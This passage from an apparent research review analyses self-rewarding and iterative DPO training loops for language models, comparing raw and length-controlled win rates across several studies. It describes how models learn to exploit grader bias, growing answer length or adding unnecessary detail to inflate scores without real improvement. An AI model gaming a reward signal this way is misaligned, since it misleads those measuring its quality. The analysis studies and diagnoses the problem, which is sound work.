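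For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments. The untrained model had followed the required format in more than 99% of validation samples, so both sets of plans were almost certainly within about 750 words. The trained model's plans may still have been longer on average, but length could have influenced this result far less than it could in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Because outside experts judged the plans, the result is also better evidence of improvement than a rubric score.

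Plans still became more complicated despite the limit. Experts judged the trained model's plan clearer to carry out in only 43.7% of comparisons and more feasible in 36.4%. The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same plans stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100 for the expert study.

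A hard limit also doesn't remove the incentive to write longer responses below it. A model can still earn more reward by expanding a 500-word plan to 740 words if the added sentences meet more criteria. The limit must therefore suit the task. A 750-word limit would do little to keep an answer about a headache brief.

### A reward without a list of criteria

The incentive for coverage comes from adding up criteria, so a reward of another kind may avoid it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, propose FLIP, in which a model reads only the answer and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by the F1 score:

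$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of words in the guess that appear in the real instruction, and $R$ is the share of words in the real instruction that appear in the guess.

Suppose the instruction is "Explain why the sky is blue". A focused answer might lead to a guess that matches it exactly and earn a reward of 1. An answer that also covers other topics might lead to "Explain why the sky is blue and how sunsets and rainbows form". That guess contains all six of the original words but is twelve words long, so $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and the reward falls to 0.67. Under a rubric, the digressions might have earned extra points.

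FLIP does not penalize every kind of length, because an answer could repeat itself without changing the grader's guess at the question. A very short answer may not contain enough information to reveal the question. Wang and colleagues found the method particularly effective on longer outputs. In their reinforcement learning experiment, two outside models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, served as graders for OLMo3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with a response limit of 16,000 tokens.

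FLIP's main weakness is that an answer can make the question obvious and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models on choosing the best of four answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With FLIP, the models averaged 59.6% at picking the answer that stayed on topic, but only 27.9% at picking the factually correct one.

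## How much of the reported improvement survives

Yuan and colleagues published no length-controlled (LC) win rates, so the best evidence on how much of their improvement was real comes from later experiments. The most useful ones report a model's raw and LC win rates before training and after each round. In loops where the model judged its own answers and nothing restrained length, correcting for length removed most of the gain. Much more of the gain remained in loops that restrained length or had more reliable labels.

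### A prompted judge with no length control

Chen and colleagues ran a close copy of the original loop as a baseline for their method, DICE. The model graded its own answers with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt and was then trained with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. Both starting models had already had a round of DPO training on UltraFeedback, and neither had special training as a judge.

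| | Zephyr 7B: raw | Zephyr 7B: LC | Llama 3 8B: raw | Llama 3 8B: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 10.71% | 12.69% | 15.50% | 18.20% |
| Round 1 | 17.81% | 15.36% | 21.31% | 20.30% |
| Round 2 | 17.89% | 14.14% | 22.42% | 21.80% |
| Round 3 | 17.23% | 13.95% | 19.78% | 16.86% |

After two rounds, Zephyr had gained 7.18 points in raw win rate but only 1.45 in length-controlled win rate. Llama had gained 6.92 points in raw win rate and 3.60 in length-controlled win rate. After the third round, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 1.34 points below its level before training began, although its raw win rate was still 4.28 points above.

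The paper doesn't report answer lengths for this baseline, but the answers very probably got longer. Both models' raw rates started below their LC rates and were above them after two rounds.

The growth in length is a little surprising here, because the search for a length penalty had returned zero for this judge. One explanation is that a prompted judge gives many answers the same score. Even a tiny penalty would settle every tie in favour of the shorter answer, which could change the chosen answers from moderately longer than the rejected ones to much shorter. Zero could then be the best penalty even if it left the chosen answers somewhat longer.

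Some of the LC gain may not have come from self-judging. Chen and colleagues also gave the same Llama model two more rounds of DPO on its old UltraFeedback pairs, updating the reference model between rounds. Its LC rate reached 22.50%, slightly higher than with self-judged pairs. For Zephyr, the old pairs worked much worse than self-judged ones, and the LC rate fell to 4.58% in the second round.

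The self-judged loop looks better on Arena-Hard. Llama's score rose from 22.3% to 28.0% in two rounds, compared with 23.6% after training on the old pairs. The paper labels these scores as length-controlled, and the judge was Mistral Large 2 instead of GPT-4. The margin of error for the Llama models is about two points, so this gain is probably real.

### A replication that reports answer lengths

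Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the plain loop on a Mistral 7B base model that they had fine-tuned on about 6,000 example answers, and on Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. They first trained both models to judge answers, using a small set of examples. In each of three rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and graded them.

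For the instruction-tuned model, they report both win rates, answer length and two tests with known answers.

| | Raw | LC | Length (characters) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 | 59.69 | 49.43 |
| Round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 | 59.79 | 50.04 |
| Round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 | 59.54 | 50.64 |
| Round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 | 59.48 | 49.81 |

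Over three rounds, the raw win rate rose by 12.30 points, more than in Yuan and colleagues' two rounds of DPO, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate rose by only 0.49. The first round raised the LC win rate by 3.22 points. The next two lowered it by 2.73, while the raw win rate rose by another 2.35 points and answers grew by another 955 characters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length bias may have produced a "false improvement".

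MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed, so the model's knowledge and arithmetic seem to have stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to the small learning rate and to training prompts that had little in common with these tests. The experiment provides the fullest record of an uncontrolled self-judged loop among those compared here, though it includes no human ratings.

The weaker Mistral model improved very little on either measure. Its raw rate rose from 6.35% to 7.22% and its LC rate from 10.65% to 10.74%, while its answers grew from 965 characters to 1,192. This is probably because it was a very poor judge. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, it graded the better answer higher only about half the time, no better than guessing. The instruction-tuned model did so about 60% of the time.

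A further check on the weaker model compared its grades with its implicit reward. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This was true even for pairs from the previous round, where the implicit reward should largely reproduce the labels the model had just trained on. The new version of the judge therefore reversed about half of the previous version's decisions. A judge this unreliable could still consistently prefer longer answers, which would explain why length grew when quality didn't.

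### Raw and LC gains across studies

The table below shows gains in percentage points over the model that entered each loop. It includes the runs with length control and the iterative DPO runs of Liu and colleagues, whose labels came from GPT-4 rankings and an external reward model. SCIR is Zhou and colleagues' own method.

| Study | Starting model and method | Self-judged | Length control | Raw gain | LC gain | LC gain ÷ raw gain | Change in length |
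|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, prompted judge, 2 rounds | Yes | No | 7.18 | 1.45 | 0.20 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, prompted judge, 2 rounds | Yes | No | 6.92 | 3.60 | 0.52 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, prompted judge, 3 rounds | Yes | No | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.10 | +24% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted judge, 3 rounds | Yes | No | 12.30 | 0.49 | 0.04 | +85% |
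| Liu and colleagues | OpenChat 3.5, iterative DPO, 3 rounds | No | No | 45.2 | 27.8 | 0.62 | about +300% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenChat 3.5, penalized DPO, 3 rounds | No | From round 2 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 0.87 | +49% |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, DICE, 2 rounds | Yes | Yes | 9.45 | 8.02 | 0.85 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DICE, 2 rounds | Yes | Yes | 15.49 | 9.35 | 0.60 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SCIR, 3 rounds | Yes | Round 3 | 17.89 | 14.11 | 0.79 | +104% |
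| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, SCIR, 3 rounds | Yes | From round 2 | 18.26 | 12.96 | 0.71 | +37% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct, self-rewarding, 4 rounds | Yes | Rounds 1 and 4 | 10.27 | 10.02 | 0.98 | +3% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct, meta-rewarding, 4 rounds | Yes | Yes | 14.35 | 13.97 | 0.97 | +3% |

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports an LC gain of 16.52 points over the original Llama model. The table uses the version fine-tuned on judging examples as its starting point, because the loop began there.

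The four loops with a prompted self-judge and no length control gained between 0.1 and 3.6 LC points, while the self-judged loops with some length control gained between 8 and 14. Length control can't explain the whole difference, since DICE and SCIR also changed how the model labels its answers. Labels clearly matter a great deal, since OpenChat gained 27.8 LC points with Starling as the reward model even though its answers became four times as long.

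### Why the ratio is not a share

A ratio of 0.20 doesn't mean that 20% of the improvement was real and 80% was length, because the ratio can be negative or greater than 1, which a share can't be. After its third round with the prompted judge, Llama had a raw gain but an LC loss, for a ratio of −0.31. Zhou and colleagues' weaker Mistral model, trained with the external reward model Skywork-Reward, gained 4.79 raw points and 5.73 LC points, for a ratio of 1.20.

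The ratio also depends on how long the answers were at the start. Suppose two models make the same progress and, to keep the arithmetic simple, every prompt is alike. For both models, better content raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5, from −2 to −1.5 at the reference length, and longer answers raise them by a further 1.3. One model starts with short answers, which lower its log-odds by 1.3, and ends at the reference length. The other starts at the reference length and ends with long answers, which raise its log-odds by 1.3.

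| | LC rate | Raw rate | LC gain ÷ raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers at first | 11.9% → 18.2% | 3.6% → 18.2% | 0.43 |
| Reference length at first | 11.9% → 18.2% | 11.9% → 45.0% | 0.19 |

Content accounts for the same part of the change in both models, but one model's ratio is more than twice the other's. The length-controlled win rate can also remove credit for useful detail.

A causal estimate needs two runs that differ only in length control, and two experiments come close. A length penalty added 5.6 LC points to one round of DICE on Zephyr, and a second penalty added 5 points to Liu and colleagues' three rounds on OpenChat. Restraining length thus changed what the models learned as well as how much they wrote. The small LC gain of an uncontrolled loop fairly describes the model it produced, but it probably understates the improvement possible with the same judge and length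 control.

After two rounds, the four uncontrolled self-judged loops had ratios of LC gain to raw gain between 0.12 and 0.59. Applying these ratios to Yuan and colleagues' raw gain of 10.5 points between M1 and M3 would leave an LC gain of roughly 1 to 6 points. This is a rough guess, because M1 was much larger than the models in those loops and started with unusually short answers for its size.

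### Training only on labels that agree

SCIR, short for Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, is Zhou and colleagues' response to the disagreement between a model's grades and its implicit reward. For two answers to a prompt, let $P$ be the preference probabilities that follow from the implicit reward and $Q$ those from the prompted judge. The judge compares the answers side by side, and $Q$ averages its verdicts over two prompts and both orders. If $P$ puts more than 70% on one answer, the loss for the judge is

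$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)=-\sum_i Q_i\log P_i,$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of its uncertainty, and training treats $P$ as fixed. The same rule applies with the roles reversed. DPO then trains only on pairs where the two methods name the same winner.

The right-hand side of the equation is lowest when $Q$ puts all its probability on the answer that $P$ prefers. The loss therefore trains the judge to be certain as well as to agree. This makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If both methods favour long answers, they can confidently agree on the longer one. On RewardBench, though, the labels on which they agreed were more accurate than either method's labels alone.

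SCIR raised the instruction-tuned model's LC rate from 22.06% to 35.02%. Its answers grew from 1,576 characters to 2,122 in the first round, before a length penalty on the judge's scores took effect, and then changed little. The weaker model's LC rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% as its answers grew from 953 characters to 1,941. Its final answers were still slightly shorter than the reference answers on average, and its original ones may well have been too short.

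To see how much the length penalty contributed, the researchers repeated the weaker model's last round without it. The LC rate was 23.44% instead of 24.92%, and answers were 142 characters longer. Most of the last round's 6.43-point gain therefore remained. Dropping the consistency loss or the filter on disagreeing pairs lowered the LC rate further, to 22.69% and 22.43% respectively.

As with the plain loop, scores on MMLU (exam knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic) barely changed, even though the LC score rose by 13 or 14 points. The model may still give better answers to everyday requests, but these two tests can't confirm the gain.

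### Questions with known answers

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested self-rewarding without an evaluation judge, measuring the share of exactly correct answers on five tests: two sets of school science questions from ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K. The training prompts came from Open Assistant and from the training questions of the same five tests, without their answers.

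The plain loop in this experiment ranked five answers to each prompt by a form of implicit reward, using the initial model as the reference, and trained on the best and worst answers. Wang and colleagues found that small models were too weak for prompted grading, and that using it lowered accuracy from the first round.

CREAM itself ranks the answers a second time with the previous version of the model. The consistency rate $C$ is the average share of answer pairs that the two versions put in the same order. The loss is a mixture of the usual DPO loss and the loss with the labels swapped:

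$$-C\log\sigma(u)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-u),$$

where $u$ is the preference margin. It is lowest at $\sigma(u)=C$. With ordinary DPO, the model can always lower the loss by widening the margin, but here it stops at a limit set by how consistent the rankings are. If $C$ is 0.92, the best margin is about 2.4.

Average accuracy on the five tests went as follows.

| | Llama 3: plain | Llama 3: CREAM | Llama 2: plain | Llama 2: CREAM |
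|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.24 | 80.24 | 49.35 | 49.35 |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 48.00 | 48.83 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 40.08 | 50.51 |
| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 | – | – |
| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 | – | – |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 | – | – |

The plain loop improved Llama 3 by less than a point in its first round and then made it steadily worse. By the fifth round, Llama 3 had lost nearly 12 points on average, and its GSM8K score had fallen from 78.39 to 59.29. Llama 2 lost more than 9 points in two rounds. Length bias in an evaluation judge can't explain these losses.

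On the same prompts, Llama 2 reached 59.35 in two rounds with labels from an external reward model, helped by the tests' correct answers. It reached only 50.51 with CREAM, which mostly kept it from getting worse. For Llama 3, CREAM's gain of more than 3 points is good evidence that self-generated labels can improve accuracy, although the model practiced on similar questions, which may limit how far the gain extends.

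In CREAM's first round, the consistency rate averaged 0.39, and below 0.5 the loss favours the answer that the model ranked lowest. The rate was probably low because of how the second ranking was made. There was no earlier round to compare with, so Wang and colleagues ranked the answers by their total log-probability under the initial model. Total log-probability tends to favour short answers, whereas the implicit reward tends to favour long ones. The first round may therefore have worked partly as an accidental length control, though confirming this would require the lengths of the answers.

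Results were more mixed for Liu and colleagues' penalized run. It gained 32.8 LC points, but its average on six tests with known answers fell from 69.65 to 68.71, so a large LC gain does not guarantee a general gain in ability. Its score rose from 52.52 to 57.57 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and fell from 82.82 to 78.29 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

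### Gains that stop after a few rounds

Chen and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' uncontrolled loops with a prompted self-judge followed a similar course. Averaged over the four starting models, their gains over the starting point were:

| | Raw gain | LC gain |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 6.0 points | 2.5 points |
| After round 2 | 6.6 points | 1.8 points |
| After round 3 | 6.0 points | 0.1 points |

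After the first round, all four models had LC rates 1.9 to 3.2 points higher than before. Any one of these gains could be noise, but it is less likely that all four are. By the third round, the average LC gain had disappeared, while the raw gain had not shrunk. The plain loop seems to produce a small real improvement early on, which is lost with further training.

Prompt reuse, which Chen and colleagues blame for their third-round drop, can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues drew a new random sample of prompts in each round, and the plain loop's LC rate still fell after the first round.

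Worsening labels are a more general explanation. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the plain loop's labels became less accurate on RewardBench from round to round, even where the grades and the implicit reward agreed, while labels made with SCIR became more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' plain loop on Llama 3, successive versions of the model picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts at first and 12% a round later, compared with 19% and 59% for CREAM. Two random rankings of five answers would agree on both 5% of the time.

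Better labels delay the decline but may not prevent it. CREAM's accuracy on Llama 3 peaked in the third round, and SCIR added only 0.19 LC points in its third round on the instruction-tuned Mistral. Meta-rewarding still gained 4 LC points in its fourth and last round, so progress does not end after a fixed number of rounds.

### How far to trust the differences

Many of the smaller gains are within the margin of error. At a win rate of about 13%, the standard error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is up to 1.2 points, and up to 1.7 points for the difference between two models. Zephyr's LC gain of 1.45 points could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues list two LC rates for the instruction-tuned Mistral model before the loop, 23.52% and 22.06%, which differ by about the same amount.

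Differences in evaluation set-up can also change the measured gains. When the meta-rewarding researchers evaluated the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 24.57%, compared with 22.92% on the public leaderboard, and they suspect a different prompt template was the cause. Chen and colleagues took their Llama model's starting win rates from Meng and colleagues' paper, so its gains may include a similar difference in set-up. The gains in these comparisons also appear to come from single training runs, which can't show how much results vary by chance.

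Tuning is another reason to doubt the reported improvement. Chen and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2 for both the prompted judge and DICE, so even the judge's small LC gains may be inflated. The length controls also differed between runs and rounds, and earlier results may have influenced when they were applied.

GPT-4 judged all the AlpacaEval comparisons, so the LC gains could partly reflect its bias toward certain formatting or tone. The Arena-Hard results with Mistral Large 2 and Wang and colleagues' accuracy scores reduce this concern for some methods, but do not remove it for meta-rewarding or SCIR, whose large gains were measured mainly by GPT-4 judges.

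The strongest evidence that the improvement is real comes from the self-rewarding run on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which gained about 10 points on both measures. Its responses grew almost no longer, so the result doesn't depend on the LC regression being right. The gain is also more than four standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the model's Arena-Hard score rose by only about 3 points, so the result supports a real improvement mainly on everyday requests.

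All the models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of Yuan and colleagues' model, and small models are often poor judges. Yuan and colleagues' M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of answer pairs, while the two Mistral models scored about 50% and 60% on RewardBench. The tests differ, but the wide gap suggests that results from the uncontrolled loops on small models may understate what a stronger self-judge can achieve.
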